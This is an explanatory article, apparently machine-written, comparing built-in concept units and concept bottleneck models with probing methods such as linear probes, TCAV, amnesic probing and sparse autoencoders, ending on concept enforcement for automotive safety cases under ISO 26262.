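# Adding neurons that represent chosen concepts to a neural network, and how this compares with probing

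## What a concept unit is and where it can sit in a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by computing many intermediate numbers. In most networks, nobody assigns a meaning to those numbers. Researchers who want to know whether the numbers represent a recognisable concept, such as a red wing, usually look for it after training, often with a probe, which is a small classifier fitted to the finished network's internal numbers. Alternatively, they can choose a concept before training, set aside a place for it inside the network, and train the network to represent the concept there. This place is called a concept unit, and it can be a neuron, an axis or a small vector.

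*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) motivates the idea with the example of a radiologist working with a model that grades knee arthritis from x-rays. She sees a bone spur and wants to know whether the grade would change if the model took it into account, but an ordinary network gives her no way to enter that information.

### Layers, activations and losses

A network is a sequence of functions called layers. In a typical layer, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Image networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture, and a neuron repeated in this way is called a filter. A bird classifier with 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer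 represents each photograph as 512 numbers at that layer, and the last layer converts them into one score per species.

Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many photographs. The loss has no term for wings, but if wing colour helps to separate species, training will tend to produce activations that encode it, in whatever arrangement lowers the loss.

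### Why a concept usually spreads over many neurons

Networks rarely represent each concept with a single neuron. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must share filters. They also measured this sharing in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. For each of 1,189 labelled concepts (scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures, colours), they compared one well-chosen filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer. The combinations did better on average, by up to a factor of four even for plain colours. Some advantage is built in, since a single filter is a combination with one non-zero weight, but for most categories, accuracy at recognising a concept kept rising until the combination held about 50 filters.

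The geometry behind this goes by the name of superposition, and the standard account of it is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Suppose that each concept i has a direction dᵢ of length one in the space of activations, and that the layer's activations are the sum of the concepts present, each at strength aᵢ:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Measuring h along d₁ then gives a₁ plus an error, a₂(d₁·d₂) + a₃(d₁·d₃) + …, which vanishes only if the directions are at right angles. Two neurons allow only two such directions. Three directions can fit in the plane at 120 degrees to each other, which gives each pair a product of −½. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½. The curve that zeroes negative values removes those two. If two concepts are present at that strength, each of their readings drops to ½. The scheme therefore works well for concepts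 that seldom occur together, but at least one of the two neurons must respond to more than one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

Some neurons respond to a single concept, and *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that a layer in a real network often contains both these neurons and ones that respond to several concepts. But the concept someone wants may not have a neuron of its own. Better tools for separating activations into components do not fully solve this problem. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) split networks' activations into learned components and compared these with HowNet, a dictionary in which experts break word meanings into basic elements. A few components matched a whole element, but more often an element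 was spread across several components from different layers.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), superposition arises because ordinary architectures permit it, and a different design or constraint can discourage it.

### The concept loss

A concept unit adds such a constraint through the loss. Each training photograph needs a concept label as well as a species label: red wing, yes or no. The training program then minimises

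total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

where the concept loss penalises the unit for disagreeing with its label (summed over units, if there are several) and λ is a number that the developers pick. Take a photograph of a red-winged bird for which the network gives the correct species a probability of 0.25 and the unit gives "red wing" a probability of 0.6. The task loss is 1.39 and the concept loss 0.51. With λ = 1 the concept accounts for more than a quarter of the total. With λ = 0.01 it contributes about 0.005, and training will sacrifice the unit's accuracy for almost any gain on species.

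As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network whose unit represents the concept in name only. Koh and colleagues treat an infinite λ as equivalent to first training the concept units on their labels alone, then training the rest of the network on the values those units produce. At values in between, training on the task can make a unit represent something other than its label.

People sometimes call such a unit a "functional neuron", but that term has no settled meaning in machine learning, and the relevant work uses others. A "concept bottleneck" is a layer of concept units through which all information about the task must pass. "Concept enforcement" comes from Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*. They worked at the car supplier Continental and wanted outputs inside the network to have known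 meanings, so that engineers could write checkable rules about them, such as that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use "concept alignment" for the general principle of making internal variables correspond to human concepts, which is narrower than aligning AI systems with human goals.

### Four places to put the unit

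A low concept loss shows that the unit's value goes up and down with the concept, but not that the species prediction depends on the unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a part of a model as representing a concept only if the part activates on instances of the concept and removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Whether a concept unit meets the second condition depends largely on where it sits in the network.

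For example, a network might be shown a photograph of a red-winged blackbird with its wing in shadow. The "red wing" unit has the value 0.1, and the network classifies the bird as a Brewer's blackbird, which has no red on it. A birder who can see the red patch changes the unit's value to 1, and the network recomputes everything that depends on it.

The simplest place for the unit is beside the species output, as an extra output. The unit computes a(h) from the last shared layer h, and the species output computes its scores f(h) from the same layer. Overwriting a(h) doesn't change h, so f(h) stays the same and the answer is still Brewer's blackbird, however accurate the unit is and however large λ was. Koh and colleagues draw this as c ← x → y, where the input x leads to the concept c and the target y along separate branches, with no arrow from c to y. The extra output does affect the species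 scores through training, because its loss helps shape the shared layers. In their bird experiment, a network of this type named species slightly better than the standard one.

A concept unit can sit in a bottleneck layer, which all information from the input must pass through to reach the output. Koh and colleagues write such a model as f(g(x)), where g computes concept values from the photograph and f computes species scores from those values alone. Suppose f is a weighted sum in which "red wing" has a weight of +4 for red-winged blackbird and −1 for Brewer's blackbird (invented figures). Raising the unit from 0.1 to 1 then raises the first score by 3.6 and lowers the second by 0.9, which changes the answer if Brewer's blackbird was ahead by less than 4.5. Anyone can calculate this effect before changing the unit. The other concept values don't change, because the network computed them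 from the photograph.

An intervention changes the model's value for a concept, and it can improve the prediction even if the concept does not cause the target in reality. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which does not cause arthritis but could occur with it often enough that correcting the model's value for swelling improves the predicted arthritis grade.

A drawback of the bottleneck is that two species with identical values on every listed concept receive identical scores, however different they look. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, formally states the underlying assumption that, given the concept values, the input contains no further information about the target. Few lists of concepts are complete enough to satisfy this assumption.

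An aligned axis avoids the bottleneck's drawback by leaving the layer at its full width. Training makes one of the 512 neurons follow "red wing" and leaves the other 511 free. The axis doesn't have to be a single neuron. Schwalbe and Schels treat a concept as a direction w in the layer's space, and a single neuron is the special case in which w points along one coordinate. Overwriting the concept then means adding 0.9 × w to the activations (if w has length one). The later layers receive the altered value, so the species scores can change, but the construction doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose the designated neuron and a free neuron both follow wing colour, and the later layers use only the free one. Overwriting the designated neuron then leaves the scores unchanged, even if the concept loss and the task loss are both as low as possible. In most real networks, the scores will depend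 on the designated neuron more than in this example but less than in a bottleneck, and only a test on the trained network can show how much.

The last arrangement is an additive path with a remainder. Here the network builds its final representation as an explicit sum,

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + r

in which each concept value c multiplies its own vector v, and the remainder r holds everything that the listed concepts miss. If the species scores are weighted sums of h, each score splits into one contribution per concept plus one from the remainder. Overwriting "red wing" then moves each score by a fixed amount, 0.9 times that concept's weight for the species, whatever r contains. With the weights from the bottleneck example, red-winged blackbird again gains 4.5 on its rival. But r comes from the photograph too, and it may carry its own trace of a dark wing. If that trace favours Brewer's blackbird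 strongly enough, the correction arrives in full and the answer is still wrong.

The remainder is a side channel, a path to the output that goes around the concept units. Koh and colleagues object to side channels because they prevent anyone from intervening on a single concept in isolation. Gao and colleagues are more lenient. They consider a model to have built-in interpretability if its concept units lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. By their account, models with a side channel pass this test, but with some loss of fidelity. They also describe how the developers of CB-LLM, a language model, partly addressed the problem by using adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel.

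### Attribute classifiers before deep learning

The bottleneck predates the networks that now contain it. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 separate classifiers for describable features of a face, such as "smiling", "bald" or "wearing lipstick". A final classifier used their outputs for two photographs to decide whether both showed the same person. Online workers supplied more than 125,000 confirmed labels in a month for under $5,000. With these attributes alone, the system judged 83.62% of pairs correctly on the benchmark Labeled Faces in the Wild, making about a quarter fewer errors than the previous best. The same year, in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used an attribute layer to recognise animals for which the system had no training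 pictures. Their dataset describes 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes. A system can learn "has stripes" from some of these animals and then recognise a new one from its description. Theirs chose correctly among ten unseen kinds 40.5% of the time.

Training the attribute detectors separately was a weakness, because the best detectors do not necessarily give the best final answers. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, 2015) kept the attributes but trained for the final answer directly, and accuracy on unseen classes rose from 41.0% to 48.5% for animals and from 12.3% to 26.9% for birds. (Part of the gain came from graded attribute values; with yes-or-no values the new method reached at most 44.8% and 22.8%.) On the birds, the attribute predictions got worse. Deep networks trained end to end, with no prescribed step between pixels and answer, then became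 far more accurate than attribute methods. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reached 99.63% on the face benchmark, though with at least 100 million training images and under rules that allowed outside data. The idea came back around 2018, when researchers began to build the concept stage out of deep networks for tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease and answering questions about images. Accuracy was no longer the main obstacle, and the opacity of end-to-end networks had become a problem in fields such as medicine and car safety. Koh and colleagues then simplified the method to two changes that work with almost any network, resizing one layer to one neuron per concept and adding a concept loss. Of the papers on concept bottlenecks that Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

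## Reading concepts from a finished network with probes

Most networks have no concept units, and adding them requires retraining, whereas a probe works on the network as it is. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once, and made sure that their probes did not affect the network.

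### Fitting a probe

Suppose someone wants to know whether a finished bird classifier represents "red wing" in its second-to-last layer. They fix the network's weights, run a few hundred photographs with concept labels through it, and record the layer's 512 activations for each one. Then they fit a linear classifier to the activations, choosing one weight per neuron and a constant so that the weighted sum plus the constant tends to be positive for red wings and negative for other wings. Finally, they test the linear classifier on labelled photographs that they didn't use to fit it.

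Two neurons and four photographs are enough to show how this works (with invented numbers):

| Photograph | Red wing | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 1 |
| B | yes | 5 | 3 |
| C | no | 2 | 2 |
| D | no | 4 | 4 |

No cut-off on neuron 1 separates the red wings from the others, because D lies between A and B. No cut-off on neuron 2 works either, because there C lies between A and B. But neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is 2 for both red wings and 0 for both others. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −1 therefore gives red wings a score of 1 and the others −1, which the usual conversion turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose four new photographs have activations of (6, 4) and (2, 0.5) for red wings and (3, 3) and (5, 3.8) for the others. Their scores are 1, 0.5, −1 and 0.2. The last score should be negative, so the held-out accuracy is 75%, where guessing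 would give 50%.

Perhaps neuron 2 follows the brightness of the photograph, and neuron 1 does too, except that its value is 2 higher if the wing is red. The probe then detects the red wing by subtracting the brightness. Neither neuron represents "red wing" on its own, and the developers may never have thought about wings.

Alain and Bengio mostly used probes to predict a network's own classes. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, and it rarely rose along the way. A layer can't contain more information about the photograph than the layer before it, but it can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. For example, the raw pixels contain the answer to "is the wing red?", but a weighted sum can't extract it. A linear probe can therefore fail on a concept that is present,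 because it succeeds only when a weighted sum can extract the concept.

### From a probe to a concept's influence on a class

The weights of a probe also define a direction in the space of activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) call this direction a concept activation vector. To get one for "striped", they collect pictures of striped things and random other pictures, fit a linear classifier to the activations, and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary. In the two-neuron example, this vector is (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length one. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) reserve the word "probing" for classifiers with several classes, often grammatical ones, but the fitting works the same way.

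Kim and colleagues wanted to know how much a concept matters to a class. For one photograph with activations h, a class score s and a concept vector v, they calculate

S = limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of [s(h + εv) − s(h)] / ε = ∇s(h) · v

This is the directional derivative, the rate at which the class score rises when the activations move a tiny step towards the concept. If the score for red-winged blackbird were 3 × neuron 1 + neuron 2, the derivative would be 3 × 0.71 − 0.71, or about 1.4, so moving towards "red wing" would raise the score. In a real network the later layers are not a simple weighted sum, so the derivative differs between photographs. The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") summarises the results as the share of a class's photographs for which S is positive, however small S is. A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step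 towards stripes raises the zebra score in 80% of zebra photographs.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

They also tested the method where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on captions should do badly once they are gone, so accuracy on caption-free pictures showed what each network relied on. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty online workers tried to work out the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would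 give 50%.

One application of TCAV was to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (1) as moderate (2), and one kind of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for mild disease, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. The doctor who reviewed this wanted to tell the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV gave her a plausible explanation of the error but no way to correct it.

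The method's weak point is the direction of the concept vector. In the two-neuron example, if the class score equals neuron 2, the brightness, then turning a wing red changes only neuron 1 and has no effect on the score. But the probe subtracts brightness, so its vector points towards darker photographs as well as redder wings, and the derivative is −0.71 for every photograph. The TCAV score is then 0, as if red wings always counted against the species. Repeating the fit with other random pictures doesn't help if every fit subtracts brightness again. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows in controlled experiments that vectors from the widely used type of classifier could produce arbitrary scores when a network was insensitive to a concept and the score should have been 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) criticises the yes-or-no count, which can vary a lot when it uses a single vector. A derivative of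 0.01 counts as much as one of 10, so a slight tilt of the vector can flip the result for a whole class. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), concept vectors can also differ in their effect from layer to layer, mix with other concepts and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

### Matching single neurons to concepts

Researchers can also skip the fitting and check whether any neuron already follows the concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image networks, using a dataset in which most labels mark the exact pixels that show a concept. For each filter, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions above that level in every picture. They scored the match between these regions and the labelled ones by dividing the overlap by the combined area. If a filter's regions cover 100 pixels,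 the label covers 200, and they share 60, the score is 60/240, or 0.25. They called a filter a detector if its score over the whole dataset exceeded 0.04.

That is a low bar, because an overlap of 12 pixels would be enough with those two areas. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that even the best examples in the paper only reach 0.3, and that only a small fraction of units in the most "interpretable" network gets above 0.04. Bau and colleagues had already reported that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last filter layer as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

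Bau and colleagues tested whether concepts align with single neurons by applying a rotation. They replaced that layer's 256 filters with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that the next layer could undo the mixing exactly. The network could therefore make the same predictions, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Ordinary training seems to place some concepts on single neurons more than chance would, but the task doesn't require it and the effect is fragile. It shrank considerably when they trained the network with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors.

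### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Even 97% accuracy from a probe doesn't prove that the network has learned the concept, partly because probes on untrained networks can score almost as well. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the same with text in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, which used networks that read sentences word by word. For parts of speech, probes on a network with random weights came within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained network. For a much finer grammatical labelling with 1,327 tags, they came within 8 points.

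Their explanation is that a random network scrambles its input but preserves the information in it, so the probe can recover which words are next to each other and memorise the tags that go with them. They checked this by predicting neighbouring words from the activations, which worked better with the untrained network than with any trained one. When they fitted the tagging probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, too few for much memorising, the untrained network did worse than all the trained ones, and even worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

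Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a measurement. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. No network has learned these tags, and a probe can only get them right by memorising the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found:

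| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags and could have got most of its result by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained version of the model, so the probe on the trained layer depended much less on recognising individual words. Their accuracies were 96.6% and 96.3%, which alone would suggest that the second layer had learned next to nothing about parts of speech.

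*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not being much like language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best model for the task only memorises. The paper proposes comparing the information in the network's activations with the information in a simpler version of them. Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), reports later work that found the two criteria almost equivalent. It adds that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it's less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. Control tasks are still the standard precaution, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends them as of November 2026.

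A selective probe can still find information that doesn't affect the output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) set up such a case with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the decision. They then probed for tense using sentences in both tenses. For the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 82.2% after training on the past tense alone and 82.4% after training on the same amount of mixed data. For the other networks, the difference was at most two points.

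Much of this information came from the word vectors, which the networks had taken from earlier training on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, still above the 50% for guessing, and again it made little difference whether tense had varied. In another test, the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, while the letter c appeared in half of the strings at random. A probe could detect whether a string contained c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information. All of these networks are small by current standards, but there is no obvious reason why a larger one, with more capacity, would keep less of it.

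To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and look at the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed concepts from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them. They fit a linear probe, flattened the activations along the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common answer. In the bird example, one round is enough, because flattening along (1, −1) moves A to (2, 2) and B to (4, 4), which makes them identical to C and D. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, because any damage to the activations may hurt predictions.

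BERT's word accuracy before removal was about 94% throughout:

| Concept removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
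| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The clearest result is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing this information lowers performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. A probe for the start of a phrase does far better than the 59% it would get by always giving the more common answer, but removing that information doesn't hurt performance. Across the six concepts in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, although six is a small sample. The results for grammatical relations are not very informative because the method removed 738 of the 768 available directions, and removing that many leaves almost nothing intact, even when the directions are random.

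The result for phrases also depends on the set-up. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than random removal did. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries at this layer, or it may have used them only in earlier layers.

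Removing a concept can also remove other information. Flattening the bird activations changes neuron 2 in photograph A from 1 to 2, so a score that depends only on brightness would change, and the change would be wrongly attributed to wing colour. Elazar and colleagues checked for this problem by giving the model the correct label again and retraining its final step. Word accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the method had removed other information along with the grammatical relations.

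Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combined probing and concept removal into a set of pass-or-fail tests. They used artificial images in which each of 18 classes is a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of edge. The networks responded to the right visual features, probes for a concept carried over between classes, and removing one concept left the others readable. The networks failed the causality test, which requires that removing a concept reduce predictions that depend on it to chance and leave other predictions unchanged. Lovering and Pavlick suspect that better tools might change this result, since their removal method only removes what a linear probe can find.

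An aligned axis needs the same kind of removal test as a direction that someone found with a probe.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody has named in advance. It is a second, small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as accurately as possible by combining a few features from a long list, which it learns during training. Afterwards, people or language models look at what activates each feature and name it. If the features were the network's real components, training the autoencoder again should produce the same ones.

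Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights, between training runs. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Runs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, shared 30% of their features. Runs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in no other. Many of these features had sensible descriptions, so a convincing description is poor evidence that another run would find the same feature.

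Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and a feature reappeared in another run with an average probability of about 0.75. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's result, because the two studies used different models, numbers of features and criteria for a match, and Paulo and Belrose themselves found more overlap when the autoencoders had fewer features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting stable features hurt GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Together they cover much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides that region up differently.

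Features with similar directions may still affect the output differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing the matched features changes the output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of matched pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

Supervised linear probes are less exposed to this problem. Alain and Bengio note that fitting one is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor solution, wherever it starts. The direction a probe finds still depends on the example pictures, and the probe has to be fitted again if the network is retrained. Developers fix a concept unit's place before training, but that alone doesn't ensure that the unit will mean the same thing after every run.

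### What probing does better

Probing takes little labelled data and little computation. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried for recognising dumbbells. A concept unit usually needs a label on every training example and has to be in place before a computationally intensive training run starts. A probe also leaves the network unchanged, which matters if the network is already in use and performs well.

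Probing also lets people test for concepts that nobody thought of before training. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to an image network's "apron" class. A developer listing concepts for kitchen clothing in advance would probably not have included it. Auditors often look for biases like this, but a concept bottleneck can only show the concepts on its list.

I think the most important advantage of probes is that they are independent of the network's training. Training rewards a concept unit for matching its label, so a low concept loss partly just shows that the unit met its training target. The network was not trained to produce any particular probe reading, so probes are useful even for networks with concept units. In the earlier example of an aligned axis, a free neuron also followed wing colour, and the species scores depended on that neuron. A probe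 fitted to the 511 free neurons would reveal that they carry the concept, and a removal test could then show whether the species scores depend on it. Probes would lose this independence if the developers trained the network against the probe's readings.

Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If suppressing a concept doesn't reduce a network's accuracy, the network didn't need the concept.

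### Found and designed concepts

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that research on language models has concentrated too much on concepts that people find after training and should treat them as something to design. Her map sorts existing work by the stage at which concepts enter and by where they come from:

| Stage | Concepts from the model itself | Concepts from human sources |
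|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predicting a meaning that several wordings share | Adding facts about entities or word senses to pretraining |
| Architecture | Bottlenecks with concepts derived from a model | Bottlenecks with concepts people chose; built-in knowledge graphs |
| Producing an answer | Grouping possible next words into concepts | Reasoning along a knowledge graph |
| After training | Sparse autoencoders | Checking answers against a knowledge graph |

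A probe with human labels belongs in the bottom right cell, although Shani's examples there all involve knowledge graphs. She writes that methods applied after training don't require committing to an architecture but offer "the weakest guarantee that what is found is what is actually there", and cites the unstable autoencoder features as evidence. That evidence applies more to unsupervised features than to probes, for which the removal tests are the stronger argument. Building concepts into the architecture lets people address and edit them directly, but requires a more invasive change.

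Shani acknowledges that a designed unit may also merely correlate with its concept. She suggests testing bottlenecks the way Gerasimov and colleagues tested autoencoders, by retraining them from different random starts and checking what persists. Fixing concepts too early may also keep the model from learning distinctions it otherwise would.

There is also no shared benchmark for comparing how faithful, stable and useful found and designed concepts are. For now, a fair comparison requires fitting probes and training concept units on the same labels. Koh and colleagues did this for x-rays and birds, and the bottleneck units predicted the concepts more accurately than the probes did.

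## Digit detectors in a traffic-sign classifier

A probe and a concept unit can have the same form and differ only in how the training program uses the errors. Alain and Bengio used the errors to update only the probes' own weights. If the training program also passes the errors to the layers below, those layers change too, and the concept becomes easier to read from them.

### Passing the error down

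In the two-neuron example, the probe gave a wing that isn't red, with activations (5, 3.8), a score of 0.2. That converts to a probability of 0.55 for "red wing", and the correct value is 0, so the error is 0.55. The score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2 minus 1, so lowering neuron 1 or raising neuron 2 would reduce it. Enforcing the concept means adjusting the weights that produce these two activations. If one training step moved each neuron by half the error, the activations would become about (4.73, 4.08) and the score −0.35, which is on the correct side of zero. (Real steps are much smaller, and they change weights that all photographs share.)

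Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Stethoscopes*, control this with a single coefficient. Their stethoscope is a small two-layer network that takes a layer's activations and predicts a concept. It always learns to reduce its own loss, while the main network learns to reduce

task loss + λ × stethoscope loss

This is the total loss from the first section, except that λ can now be zero or negative. At zero, the stethoscope is an ordinary probe. A positive λ trains the layers below to represent the concept, and a negative λ trains them to make the stethoscope fail. In the example, a negative λ would reverse the step, to about (5.28, 3.53), and the score would rise to 0.75. Fuchs and colleagues get the effect of a negative λ by training the main network on flipped concept labels, which is numerically more stable.

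They tried it on simulated pictures of block towers, where the task was to predict whether the tower would stand. A tower stands if, at every joint, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the contact area. A tower is locally stable if each block would stay in place with nothing on top of it. Local stability is easy to see, but it doesn't determine whether the tower stands, because a block that sticks out too far can be held by the weight of the blocks above it, and a tower of slightly shifted blocks can lean until it falls.

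Fuchs and colleagues divided the 4,000 towers into "easy" ones, where the two properties agree, and "hard" ones, where they disagree. An image network trained on both kinds was right on 96% of towers overall, 98% of the easy ones and 94% of the hard ones. When trained only on easy towers, it was right on 66% of the hard ones. When trained only on hard towers, it was right on 51% of towers overall, no better than guessing.

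Promoting a useful concept fixed the second failure. When the stethoscope had to predict the joint at which the tower would give way, accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. This worked for λ between 0.5 and 16. Smaller values had too little effect, and larger ones put too much weight on the extra concept, until accuracy on the task fell back to chance.

Fuchs and colleagues suppressed local stability in the network trained on easy towers, which raised its accuracy on hard towers from 66% to 88%. The stethoscope's labels also covered hard towers, but the extra pictures alone don't seem to explain the gain, because using the same labels to promote local stability made accuracy on hard towers worse. Suppression has an upper limit, at a λ of around −10. To push the stethoscope's accuracy below 50%, the network has to work out the local stability and then signal the opposite, so its predictions begin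 to follow local stability again.

The suppressed information was still in the network. When Fuchs and colleagues froze the main network and kept training the stethoscope, its accuracy rose to that of an ordinary probe. They conclude that the network had kept shifting its representation, which made the concept harder to use but did not delete it. The same may happen in models such as CB-LLM that rely on adversarial training to remove concept information from a side channel. A classifier's failure during such training is weak evidence that the information is gone, and fitting a new probe to the frozen network is a better test.

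A stethoscope doesn't give the concept a fixed place in the layer and, like any extra output, offers no way to correct the answer. Schwalbe and Schels wanted named outputs for a different purpose, as evidence in a safety argument for cars.

### Why the usual safety evidence fails

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it write a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that a system is adequately safe for a given use. *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) found that the methods in the standard are not sufficient for systems based on machine learning. IEC 61508, the more general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, recommended against using AI in safety-critical functions.

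The doctoral thesis *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwalbe, 2022) gives the most detailed account of why neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary software. A successful test is evidence about similar inputs only if the function behaves smoothly around the tested one, and a change too small for people to notice can flip a network's answer. Testers also need to know what influences the output, but networks can pick up patterns in the training data that nobody thought of. Inspectors can read source code but can't make sense of a table of weights. Programmers can often repair one case in ordinary software without affecting the others, but retraining a network may change its behaviour anywhere, so every repair requires a full new round of verification.

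Schwalbe and Schels draw the safety argument as a tree in which each claim rests on narrower ones, down to the evidence. The claim that a network is unlikely to have systematic faults rests on three others: it performs safely on a representative test set, it withstands relevant disturbances, and it uses the correct concepts and relations. Evidence about internal concepts goes under the third claim. For instance, a classifier of speed-limit signs must be able to detect and distinguish digits. Schwalbe and Schels found ways to inspect a network's internal features, but few ways to measure whether it used the necessary ones.

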